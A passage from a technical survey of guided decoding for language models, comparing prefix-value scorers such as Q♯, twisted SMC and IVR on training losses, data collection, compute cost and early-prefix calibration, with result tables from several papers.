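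The twists can also reweight each next token directly, which is ordinary guidance with soft values. When Zhao and colleagues looked for rare toxic stories, guidance needed a far smaller K than sampling from the base model and resampling, and adding resampling to guidance neither helped nor hurt. Guidance uses more compute per token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that it needs two forward passes, one through the base model and one through the twist network, but considers resampling alone too limited in capacity.

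Zhao and colleagues propose training the twists with *contrastive twist learning*, which matches the distribution p(s) × ψ(s) to the distribution of prefixes under the target at every prefix length. Each update raises ψ on prefixes of responses drawn from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists weight highly. Exact target samples are often unavailable, so the program samples complete responses and weights them by their actual φ.

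Zhao and colleagues compared this loss with three others on toxic stories, one-star reviews, and infilling, where the model writes a passage that leads into a given ending. The table shows the KL divergence from the guided distribution to the target, so lower is better.

| Training loss | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
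| One-step soft targets | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| FUDGE's cross-entropy | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

The one-step targets resemble CD-Q's but use the soft Bellman equation instead of the ordinary one. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target responses from prefixes of ordinary responses.

FUDGE's loss came last in every column, which raises a concern about Q♯ because it uses the same loss when rewards are 1 or 0. However, the base models were very small by current standards, with 33 million parameters for the stories, and the attributes may have been too rare for this loss. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used the same story model and toxicity classifier and found that rejection sampling accepted only 0.99% of stories, so almost every label is close to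 0. Rare rewards are less of a problem in mathematics, where Q♯'s base models often succeed.

Kim and colleagues also tried a stricter target, for which the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%, and found that twists became hard to learn. To address this, they fine-tuned the base model on the sampler's output and trained new twists for the fine-tuned model. This modestly reduced the KL divergence from the target to the guided distribution, from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two, but it meant the base model was no longer frozen.

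### Q♯ on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The base models were Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. The scorer started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and η was 0.1. The baseline, labelled CD, guides decoding with expected values. Accuracies below are the percentage of single answers that were correct, with the accuracy of a majority vote among eight answers in brackets.

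| | Base model | CD | Q♯ | KL of CD | KL of Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 (85.8) | 77.8 (87.2) | 78.4 (88.1) | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 (90.5) | 84.5 (90.9) | 85.1 (91.4) | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 (34.3) | 24.9 (34.3) | 27.1 (37.9) | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 (57.0) | 45.3 (59.0) | 46.7 (60.1) | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The clearest difference is in KL divergence, which Q♯ cuts by more than half in all four settings. Its advantage in single-answer accuracy is small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The MATH test has 500 problems, so each score on it has a typical sampling error of about 2 points, but Q♯ scored higher every time, which is some evidence that the advantage is real.

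The results also fit the calculation for tokens A and B. On GSM8K validation problems, the baseline's divergence rose steeply as Zhou and colleagues lowered η, and its accuracy eventually fell below the unguided model's. Q♯ was much less sensitive to η.

Both methods fall far short of what exact scores could achieve. With exact soft values at η = 0.1, guided decoding would solve a problem about 96% of the time even if the base model solved it only once in 1,000 attempts. Llama 3's majority vote was right on 85.8% of GSM8K problems, so the model evidently solves most of them fairly often, yet only 78.4% of guided answers were correct. The scorer's errors must account for most of the shortfall from exact values, and scoring only 20 candidates per token may account for a smaller part.

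The same scorer was more useful for judging finished answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight unguided answers gave 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1, compared with 78.4% and 46.7% for one guided answer. By the compute formula used for VAS, choosing from eight takes roughly two and a half times as much compute.

Zhou and colleagues also guided 70-billion-parameter models on MATH:

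| | Unguided | 1B scorer | 3B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, one answer | 45.6 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, majority of 8 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one answer | 60.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, majority of 8 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 |

The KL divergence was between 3.1 and 5.2 in all the guided runs. The scorers seem to have helped Llama 3.1, but the changes for Llama 3 are too small to mean much. Zhou and colleagues point out that the guided 8B version of Llama 3.1, with a majority vote, matches a single answer from the 70B (60.1% against 60.6%). Most of the gain comes from voting, since the unguided 8B model already reached 57.0% with it.

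### Learning from comparisons

Q♯ needs a reward for every rollout. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha et al., 2025) derives the soft value from comparisons instead. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards. Each rollout from a prefix is compared with one fixed completion, and the log-odds that the rollout wins can replace its reward in the soft-value formula. The fixed completion's reward is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels.

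In practice, Bobbili and colleagues train the network to predict only the average chance of winning, which loses much of what distinguishes soft values from averages. If half the rollouts win 99% of the time and the other half 1%, the average chance is 50%, with log-odds of 0, while the soft value at η = 1 is 3.9. PITA still reached 77.1% on GSM8K with Llama 3, close to Q♯'s 78.4%, but with a KL divergence of 6.15. When Bobbili and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its rewards in Q♯, accuracy fell to 67.2%, below that of the unguided model.

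### Star graphs

On one task, expected values did as well as soft values. A *star graph* has d paths leading out from a central node. The model reads a list of the graph's edges and must write the path from the centre to a given goal. Models trained to predict the next token learn the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following its path to the end, so they are right 1/d of the time.

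Zhou and colleagues found that both kinds of guidance fix this, while fine-tuning with REINFORCE, DPO or a variant of DPO did not. Bobbili and colleagues report the accuracies, using GPT-2 models:

| | Unguided | CD | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 49.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 19.8 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| 3 paths of length 8 | 33.2 | 99.5 | 98.6 |

The theory predicts this tie. Once the model has written the first node, the rest of its path is practically fixed, so the reward is certain to be either 1 or 0. When the reward doesn't vary, the soft value and the expected value are equal. Results on star graphs therefore support guidance by prefix values in general, but they can't show which of the two values works better.

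### Which design choices mattered

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of Q♯'s other design choices on validation problems, reporting the accuracy of single answers.

| Prefixes used from each rollout | Network | Loss | Rounds | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Per-candidate | Cross-entropy | 1 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| All | Vocabulary-wide | Cross-entropy | 1 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
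| All | Per-candidate | Squared error | 1 | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| All | Per-candidate | Cross-entropy | 1 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| All | Per-candidate | Cross-entropy | 2 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

(The MATH scores are far above the 46.7% on the test, perhaps because Llama 3.1 had already seen problems from MATH's training set, which supplied the validation problems.)

Training on every prefix the base model wrote in a rollout, instead of only the first, gave the largest gains, 1.8 and 2.9 points, even though these prefixes all share one reward. The per-candidate network beat the vocabulary-wide one by about a point, matching Han and colleagues' experience. Cross-entropy beat squared error by 0.9 and 2.0 points. A second round of data collection, with openings written by the guided model, added a little over a point.

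The table has no row that swaps soft values for expected values and keeps everything else the same. With rewards of 1 and 0, that test wouldn't require new training, because both scores are functions of the same predicted probability. Without it, the comparison with CD is harder to interpret, because besides expected values, controlled decoding as Mudgal and colleagues described it uses squared error and a single round of data. If the baseline did too, those two differences alone could explain its slightly lower accuracy. They are less likely to explain its much larger KL divergence, which one would expect from putting expected values in the exponent.

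## Which texts to sample and what they cost

During guided decoding, a scorer trained on the base model's responses has to score prefixes that guidance has selected, some of which the base model would almost never write. Training on more rollouts from the base model does little to improve the scorer's accuracy on those prefixes.

Suppose guidance raises the probability of a token from 0.30 to 0.49, as in the first section's example, and does so at ten points in a response. The base model makes all ten of those choices in about 6 of every million responses, so a training set of 10,000 of its responses almost certainly contains no example of the combination, even though each choice is common on its own. The guided policy makes all ten in about 8 of every 10,000 responses, and the scorer then has to score a combination it hasn't seen in training.

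The KL divergences reported for Q♯ indicate how large the shift can be. Exponentiating a divergence gives the typical factor by which guidance raises the probability of the responses it produces. On GSM8K with Llama 3, Q♯'s divergence of 2.65 corresponds to a factor of 14. On MATH with Llama 3.1, the expected-value baseline's divergence of 26.8 corresponds to a factor of about 400 billion. A scorer can generalise to texts it has never seen, but it has to generalise much further in the second case.

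Guidance favours tokens that the scorer overrates, so it tends to reach prefixes whose scores are too high. Base-model responses rarely contain the evidence needed to correct those scores.

Imitation learning has the same problem. A program that learns to drive from recordings of an expert does well until a small error takes it somewhere the expert never went. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) calls this covariate shift and names the classic remedy, the 2011 algorithm DAgger, which trains the learner on situations it reaches itself. However, a teacher's advice can be unreliable in situations that only the learner would get into. A prefix scorer learns from base-model rollouts instead of a teacher's advice. A rollout from a strange prefix may go badly, but it is still a correct sample of that prefix's value, because the value depends only on what the base model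 would write next.

### Guided openings and unguided endings

Zhou and colleagues modelled Q♯'s data collection on DAgger. In the first round, the base model writes 16 responses to each question, and a checker marks each one correct or incorrect. The second round goes as follows:

1. Combine the base model with the current scorer to get a guided policy.
2. Pick a random switching point in the response.
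3. Let the guided policy write up to that point.
4. Let the unguided base model finish the response.
5. Check the answer and give the result as a label to every prefix from the switching point onwards.
6. Add these examples to those from the first round and train a new scorer from scratch.

The labels start at the switching point because labels for earlier prefixes would be wrong. Suppose a 300-token response switches from guided decoding to the base model after 120 tokens. The prefix at token 80 was followed by 40 guided tokens, so its outcome is likely to be better than the base model would have achieved alone. If switching points are spread evenly, about half the tokens in these responses provide no labels.

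In return, the quantity being learned stays fixed. Every label in both rounds is a sample of what the base model achieves from that prefix. The rounds differ only in which prefixes they contain, so a developer can safely pool them. (Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after the second round.)

The version of Q♯ in the proof also appends a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary at the switching point, before the base model takes over. Guidance compares many candidate tokens, and this step guarantees some evidence about each of them. The practical version omits it, presumably because most random tokens would ruin the text.

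Zhou and colleagues drop every question whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, which changes what the scorer predicts. If the base model solves a question 5% of the time, 16 responses include a success only 56% of the time, and the responses that remain after filtering are 8.9% correct on average. The filter multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every prefix of a question, here about 1.86. Two candidates with true success probabilities of 4% and 8% would get scores of 7.2% and 13.9%. The scorer therefore overestimates success on hard questions, but the ratio between candidates barely changes, so guidance should suffer little.

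### Whole responses from the guided policy

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, let the guided policy write the whole response. (A later version of the paper is *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, cited in earlier sections, and its name for the method is *iterative value refinement*, or IVR.) The procedure is:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the base model.
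2. Score them with the reward model and train the scorer on the rewards, as in CD-FUDGE.
3. Sample four new responses to each prompt from the guided policy, with a guidance weight of 2.
4. Score these and train the scorer again.

In the second round, the labels measure the guided policy's success rate instead of the base model's. In the earlier example, the base model is equally likely to write A, which leads to success 80% of the time, or B, which leads to success 20% of the time, so the prefix's value in the first round is 0.5. If the guided policy writes A 90% of the time, the second-round labels average 0.74, even if guidance changes nothing after that token. Q♯'s labels would still average 0.5.

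For a method that puts expected values in the exponent, the change can be an improvement. In the earlier example, prefix P leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6, and prefix Q always leads to 4. The first scorer would give P a value of 0, and the second, with a guidance weight of 1, would give it about 6. The second scorer can learn this only if the policy reaches P. If the base model is equally likely to write P and Q, the first scorer cuts the probability of P to 1.8%, which leaves only a 7% chance that any of four new responses includes P.

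The same labels would be wrong for Q♯, because its formula already adds the effect of later guidance and would count it twice.

IVR's target is also flawed because it omits the KL penalty that the soft value includes. Liu and colleagues define the ideal value of a prefix as the average reward under the best guided policy. In the tree from the previous section, the best policy at η = 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.999 on the right branch, whose soft value is 0.70. Putting 0.999 in the exponent instead of 0.70 favours the right branch over the left 20 times more strongly than the exact rule does.

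A second-round scorer therefore predicts the average reward of the policy guided by the first scorer with a guidance weight of 2. If a developer uses a different weight, the scorer's labels come from a different policy than the one that will finish the response. Q♯'s scorer avoids this problem.

Liu and colleagues also leave unclear which model the last scorer is meant to reweight. The formula in their text applies each new scorer to the original base model. Their pseudocode instead replaces the base model with the guided policy at the end of each round, so the next scorer would reweight probabilities that already include the previous one's effect. With the first section's tokens A and B, a guidance weight of 2 and two identical scorers, B's probability is 0.49 under the first reading and 0.68 under the second. The second reading would also require every old scorer to run during decoding.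 The experiments fit the first reading better, because they use one scorer at a time and measure the guided policy's divergence from the original base model.

### How much the extra texts helped

Liu and colleagues compared IVR with FUDGE and VAS on three tasks. The base model was a fine-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters for summarizing Reddit posts and one with 8 billion for dialogue. The scorers had 1 billion parameters. The rewards below come from a blockwise search that keeps several partial responses, extends each in several ways, and retains the highest-scoring ones. The win rates show how often GPT-4 judged the guided reply better than the base model's.

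| | Summaries: reward | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 | 64.9% |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 | 68.5% |
| IVR, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 | – |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 | 77.5% |
| DPO | – | – | 72.5% |

On the third task, following general instructions, IVR again outperformed FUDGE and VAS, with a length-adjusted win rate of 26.0% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

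The dialogue test used 300 conversations, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. That leaves little doubt about IVR's lead over FUDGE, but its lead over DPO is less certain.

For summaries, the first round produced most of the improvement over FUDGE, and the second added only 0.05. For dialogue, the second round's gain was three times the first round's lead over FUDGE. One possible reason is that dialogue replies could be up to 128 tokens long, compared with 64 for summaries, which gives guidance more chances to lead to unfamiliar text.

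Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt and the number of rounds separately in dialogue. With one round, the reward rose as responses per prompt increased from one to five, with a clear gain at four and little more at five. With four responses per prompt, the reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three.

A second round also doubles the amount of data, which could explain its benefit. But a fifth response from the base model added little, so four more would be unlikely to raise the reward by 0.3. Most of that gain probably came from the new prefixes.

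Results for token-by-token guidance of summaries point the same way. When the KL divergence rose above 0.4, the rewards of FUDGE and VAS started to fall. At 0.8, IVR reached about 3.5 and the others stayed below 3.2. A scorer trained only on base-model texts should fail first under strong guidance, which fits these results. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second round, because IVR also had four times as many responses per prompt in its first round.

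### The compute behind the comparison

Liu and colleagues put the training compute for one batch at 0.25 × 10^15 operations for FUDGE and VAS, 2.00 × 10^15 for IVR and 4.00 × 10^15 for DPO. IVR needs eight times as much compute as FUDGE because it uses four responses per prompt in each of two rounds.

These figures probably leave out the compute used to generate the responses, because training alone accounts for DPO's reported 4.00. DPO trains the 8-billion-parameter model itself, which is eight times the size of the scorer, and uses two responses per prompt, twice as many as FUDGE. Together these give 16 times FUDGE's compute, which is exactly 4.00.

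In the dialogue experiment, writing a token takes more compute than training the scorer on it. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six when it trains on the token, so the base model needs 16 billion operations to write a token and the scorer needs 6 billion to train on it. In IVR's second round, the scorer also helps choose the tokens. Generation took 4.4 times as long when it scored 20 candidates at every token as when it scored them at every fourth token, so Liu and colleagues used the sparser schedule for dialogue. The sparser schedule also gave rewards at least as good for the same divergence.

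| Operations per token of response length, in billions | FUDGE | IVR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Scoring candidate tokens | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Training | 6 | 48 | 128 |
| Total | 22 | 216 | 160 |

On a rough estimate for one pass over the data, IVR needs about ten times as much compute as FUDGE and about a third more than DPO. The estimate assumes that all responses have the same length, ignores the prompts and the reward model, and counts DPO's pass through its reference model as training. IVR still needs much less memory than DPO, because it trains only 1 billion parameters. But it slows down every response after training, whereas a model trained with DPO runs at its normal speed.

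### A rollout for every prefix

All the methods above label many prefixes with the outcome of one response, so a 200-token response takes 200 sampled tokens. Sampling a fresh rollout from each of its prefixes would take 200 tokens for the first, 199 for the next and so on, or about 20,000 in total. This total grows with the square of the length, so a 1,000-token response would need about 500,000.

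Sampling a fresh rollout from each prefix uses more tokens, but it makes the labels independent. Suppose ten neighbouring prefixes all have a true success probability of 0.5. If they share one outcome, all ten labels are 1 or all ten are 0, so their average is off by 0.5. With ten fresh rollouts, the average is typically off by about 0.16. A network makes similar predictions for such similar prefixes, so it effectively learns from that average.

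Fresh rollouts can also show where a response went wrong. When every prefix of a response is labeled with the response's final outcome, the prefixes before and after a mistake get the same label, so the scorer can learn to tell them apart only by comparing different responses. If the base model can still succeed from the first prefix but not from the second, fresh rollouts from each will show the difference.

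But 20,000 tokens would also be enough to generate 100 complete responses to the same prompt. These would give 100 independent outcomes, compared with 200 from the fresh rollouts, but would cover 100 different texts instead of variations on one. For a scorer that must handle many kinds of prefix, complete responses look like the better use of tokens in most cases.

Branching from a few chosen prefixes is a compromise. Eight rollouts from each of four points in the response (after 0, 50, 100 and 150 tokens) take about 4,000 tokens and give eight independent outcomes at each point. Every new prefix along the branches can also have a label. Branching makes the most sense when a response is long and a few decisions settle its outcome, as in a proof where the choice of method matters more than the wording.

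The best places to branch are steps where guidance could change the next token. At many steps the base model is nearly certain of that token, so a scorer has little effect. If only a fifth of the steps are uncertain, and they are spread evenly, starting rollouts from those alone would cut the 20,000 tokens to about 4,000. Branching from guided responses would also address the mismatch. Q♯'s second round already does this sparsely, with one unguided rollout from one random point in a guided text.

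Even with many rollouts per prefix, estimates of how individual token choices affect success will be imprecise. Estimating the difference between success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 rollouts from each candidate token. Halfway through a 200-token response, one such comparison requires sampling about 40,000 tokens. A scorer therefore has to learn most of these differences by pooling evidence across many similar prefixes.

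### What each method needs

The table lists what each method requires per prompt. The figure of one response for FUDGE, CD-FUDGE and VAS comes from Liu and colleagues' description of earlier methods. Training passes are the number of times a response goes through the scorer during training.

| Method | Texts sampled | Reward calls | Base-model probabilities needed | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
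| FUDGE, CD-FUDGE | 1 from the base model | 1 | None | 1 per epoch |
| CD-Q | None, if scored texts exist | 1 per unscored text | Every next token at every prefix | 1 per epoch, plus scores for every next token |
| VAS | 1 from the base model | 1 | None | 1 per epoch, which also supplies the estimates for the targets |
| IVR | 4 from the base model, 4 guided | 8 | Top 20 tokens, while sampling the guided texts | 16 |
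| Q♯ | 16 from the base model, 16 part-guided | 32 | Top 20 tokens, while sampling the guided openings | Up to 240 |

(An epoch is one pass over the training data. IVR's 16 training passes are two epochs on four responses in each of two rounds. Q♯ trains for five epochs on 16 responses in the first round and on all 32 in the second, which makes 80 + 160 = 240, or fewer if the filter removes a question.)

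Q♯'s 240 passes take less computation than they might seem to, because each one goes through a network with only 1 billion parameters, and checking a final answer takes almost none. A reward call can take much more when a model supplies the reward. In Liu and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses of a 3-billion-parameter base model. Scoring a response took more than twice as many operations as writing it, although a reward model takes less time because it reads all the tokens in parallel.

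Zhou and colleagues also reduced the delay from scoring candidates by running all 20 through the scorer in a single pass. They masked the candidates from one another, so each gets the same score as it would in its own pass.

### Rewards that need no reward model

Some rewards can be computed directly from the text. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to predict how much of a response remains. Once a response is complete, its length gives the correct label for every prefix, so labelling requires no reward model or human judgement.

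The remaining length can range from a few tokens to over 32,000. Their label for it is −(1 − γ^l), where l is the number of tokens left and γ is a constant just below 1. The label is close to 0 near the end of a response and approaches −1 when many tokens remain. At γ = 0.997, it is −0.03 with 10 tokens left, −0.45 with 200 and −0.95 with 1,000. In their tests, predicting this label gave smaller errors than predicting the length itself or its logarithm.

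Converting the prediction back into tokens underestimates the average length, because the label γ^l is exponential in the length l. If a prefix leads equally often to 100 and to 1,000 more tokens, the average is 550, but the average label converts back to about 309. With minus the length as the reward, −309 is exactly the soft value at η ≈ 333 tokens, which gives extra weight to short continuations.

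Free labels make very large training sets practical. Zhang and colleagues used about 2 million prompts from mathematics, programming and general conversation, with up to 16 responses each. Held-out error fell with more prompts, more responses per prompt and larger scorers. They also found that the full outcome was a better training target than a mixture of the outcome and the scorer's own estimates. Bootstrapping therefore seems to add little when every response has an exact label.

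The scorer gave the base model much better control of length. Asked for responses with an exact number of tokens, Qwen2.5-7B missed the target by 71% on average without guidance and by 44% with it. The scorer can also shorten solutions to maths problems. On GSM8K, with a limit of around 200 tokens, guided answers from a 3-billion-parameter model were right about 63% of the time, compared with 6% when the program simply cut the answers off. Cutting off is a weak baseline, because an unfinished solution has no answer. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to stay within a budget is a fairer one:

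| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the prompt | 198 | 81.0% |
| Guided | 192 | 86.3% |
| Budget in the prompt | 211 | 86.9% |
| Guided | 207 | 87.9% |

Guidance helped most when the budget was tight. With about ten more tokens, the advantage was only a point.

Even with free labels, someone has to generate the responses, and the values hold only for the model and sampling settings that produced those responses. Zhang and colleagues train on unguided responses, so the mismatch with guided text also remains. They rely on guidance staying close to the base model's probabilities and make no claim about larger shifts. Guidance took 4.55 times as long as ordinary generation. They cut this to 1.90 times by running the scorer only when the base model was sufficiently uncertain about the next token, which happened at 19.5% of steps.

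A company that stores its model's responses already has the labels it needs for such a scorer, as long as the model and its settings haven't changed. The same would be true for any reward that a program can compute from the finished text, such as whether code passes its tests.

### Reusing the critic from PPO

PPO training already produces a scorer, the critic, which developers usually discard afterward. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critic and used it to guide the model that PPO had trained, which serves as the frozen base model. The critic was trained on texts from successive versions of that model, so it needs no new responses or reward calls.

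PPO penalizes the model at every token for moving away from its starting point, and the critic predicts the final reward minus the penalties still to come. If PPO had found the best possible policy, these predictions would be the soft values for the original model, before PPO. Guiding the original model with them would then reproduce the PPO model, so guiding the PPO model with them would push it past that optimum. In practice PPO falls short of the best policy, which is why further guidance can help.

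Liu, Cohen and colleagues combined the critic with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method used in programs that play Go. Before choosing each token, the program explores possible continuations, spending more time on those with a high probability under the model and a high score from the critic. It then picks the next token based on how often it visited each option. They estimate that decoding with 50 explorations per token would be about 100 times slower than normal decoding, not counting savings from reusing parts of the search.

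When asked to continue a negative text in a positive tone, the PPO model succeeded 52.4% of the time alone and 86.7% with the search. On the reverse task, success rose from 65.3% to 91.1%. The gain was much smaller for a helpful and harmless chatbot, whose average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75.

The search also beat a best-of-50 baseline, but that comparison is weak. The baseline used the critic to choose among complete responses, and its success rate in the positive task was 51.5%, no better than a random choice. About half the responses succeeded on average, so a usable scorer should have found a good one for most prompts. The critic apparently scored complete responses badly. The tree search uses the actual reward whenever it reaches the end of a response, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding the critic's errors on complete responses.

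When Liu, Cohen and colleagues used the reward model instead of the critic in the search, the chatbot's reward was 1.70, slightly below the unguided model's. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models score partial texts poorly. In another test, they dropped the search, used the model's probabilities only to shortlist tokens, and sampled from the shortlist using the critic's scores alone. The reward fell to 0.89. The ordinary reweighting rule also multiplies by the model's probabilities, so this result is weak evidence of how well a PPO critic would work with that rule.

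A leftover critic costs nothing to train, but few people have one, because published models rarely come with their critics.

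## How accurate the scores are on early prefixes

Guidance starts at the first token of a response, when the scorer has the least text to evaluate and a mistake can affect everything that follows. Early scores can match the average outcome and still be useless for choosing a token, so these two kinds of accuracy have to be assessed separately.

### Calibration and discrimination

A scorer is *calibrated* if its scores match average rewards. For example, the prefixes it scores at 0.7 should lead to an average reward of 0.7. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher scores to prefixes with higher values.

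Suppose half the prefixes in a test have a true value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A scorer that outputs 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, because their average value is 0.5, but its scores can't distinguish the better prefixes from the worse ones. A scorer that outputs 0.95 and 0.35 overestimates every value by 0.15, but under the exponential rule it guides decoding exactly as well as the true values would, because the shared error cancels.

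*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean outcome in each bin. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. Park and colleagues point out that a scorer that always returns the average gets a perfect ECE of zero. In the example, the constant scorer has the better ECE (0 against 0.15), but its squared error against the true values is four times as large (0.09 against 0.0225).

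Real models can also have one of the two properties without the other. Park and colleagues studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a worked solution. Developers often read these scores as probabilities of success. On 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was right 75.6% of the time with a single answer. Using a badly calibrated process reward model from the Qwen family to choose among 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.4%. Using ReasonEval, which was fairly well calibrated from the start, gave an accuracy of only 62.8%, which is worse than choosing at random.

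Token-by-token guidance depends on the size of the score differences between candidates as well as their order, because the size determines how far the probabilities move. If a scorer doubles every difference, the developer can halve the guidance weight. But if it makes differences too large early in a response and too small later, no single weight corrects both. Averaging over all positions can hide this problem.

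### Why early labels are mostly noise

Take a prompt that the base model answers correctly half the time. The rewards of its rollouts have a variance of 0.25. At any given length, that variance splits into two parts:

variance of reward = variance of V(s) + average of V(s) × (1 − V(s)),

where s ranges over the prefixes of that length that the base model writes. A perfect scorer could predict the first part. The second part comes from chance in the rest of the response, which no scorer can predict. The table shows how the split might change as a response gets longer.

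| Point in the response | Prefix values | Predictable variance | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Early | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Late | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Complete | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

At the early point in this example, 96% of the variance in Monte Carlo labels is noise.

The same total also limits how much single tokens can matter. Because values form a martingale, the changes from one token to the next are uncorrelated, and their mean squares add up to 0.25 over the whole response. In a response of 2,500 tokens, the average squared change is therefore 0.0001, and a typical change is 0.01. If every step were an even choice between two tokens, the typical gap between the two would be 0.02. (In practice most tokens are nearly certain, so the choices that remain have larger gaps.)

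A gap of 0.02 takes many rollouts to detect. With success near 50% and n rollouts from each token, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.5/n). At n = 1,250 the standard error is 0.02, as large as the gap, and the worse token still has the higher estimate about 16% of the time. Halving the standard error to 0.01 takes 5,000 rollouts from each token.

When a network can't learn a pattern across similar prefixes, squared error and cross-entropy both push its scores towards the average label for the prompt. These scores are well calibrated but barely differ between candidates, so guidance is weakest on the prefixes with the noisiest labels.

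### How much early tokens matter

The split of the variance doesn't determine how early in a response its outcome is decided. If a few early choices decide it, the gaps in value between early prefixes can be large even though the labels are noisy.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of a single token changes the success rate. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts, and picked one position in a solution to each, nearly always among the 5% where the model was least certain of the next token. They sampled 128 completions from every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, or 347,520 in total. The success rates of the best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at a tenth of positions. The average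 gap stayed between about 6 and 8 points over the first 8,000 tokens, with no clear trend.

The true gaps are probably a good deal smaller, because noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. If five candidates all had a true success probability of 0.5, estimates from 128 completions each would still show an average gap of about 10 points, or about 6 points if the probability were 0.9. Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which all the candidates at a position were equally good, and the simulated estimates never varied as much as the real ones. This shows that some tokens are better than others, but not that the typical gap is near 7 points.

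The order of individual pairs is even less certain. Of 5,515 pairs of candidates with different estimates, Yang and colleagues could order only 26.2% with 90% confidence. This figure is probably too high, because their calculation assumes beforehand that large and small differences are equally likely, when most are small.

Other experiments suggest that early choices can matter more than later ones. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) replaced tokens at uncertain positions in model-written solutions. Replacements in the earliest fifth of positions changed final accuracy substantially, while those in the latest fifth had little effect. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with a chosen token. One base model answered correctly 70.0% of the time after its most likely first token and 55.3% after its 20th most likely. In a further-trained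 version of the model, accuracy no longer fell with the first token's rank, although the top token had a much higher probability. A scorer could learn something useful about the first token in the base model, but probably very little in the further-trained version.

Scores on early prefixes are hard to learn mainly because the labels are noisy. There is no good evidence that early tokens matter less than late ones.

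### Measuring accuracy at one position

To find out how accurate a scorer is at a given point, a developer can:

1. Hold out some prompts from training and have the base model write responses to them.
2. Cut the responses at set points, such as after 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their tokens.
3. Sample M completions from each prefix and average their rewards.
4. Compute the mean squared difference between the scores and these averages, separately for each point.
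5. Subtract the noise in the averages.

When rewards are either 1 or 0, the estimated noise variance of an average reward a is a(1 − a)/(M − 1). Skipping the last step makes comparisons between positions misleading, because the noise is largest when the success rate is near 50%. The squared error also needs to be compared with the variance of the true values, which is the squared error of a scorer that always outputs their average. The following invented results use ten completions per prefix.

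| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Scores | 0.5 for both | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Measured squared error | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Noise in the averages | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Squared error after subtraction | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Variance of the true values | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Share of variance explained | 0% | 86% |

The late scores explain most of the differences between prefixes and the early scores explain none, even though their measured errors are almost equal and the early scores look better after the subtraction.

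Even this test can overstate a scorer's accuracy if the prefixes come from different prompts, because the scorer gets credit for telling easy problems from hard ones. A stricter test for guidance is to sample completions from several candidate tokens after the *same* prefix, as Yang and colleagues did.

Han and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test for VAS. They sampled ten completions from each held-out partial answer and used the mean reward as the reference. They trained three scorers on different amounts of data:

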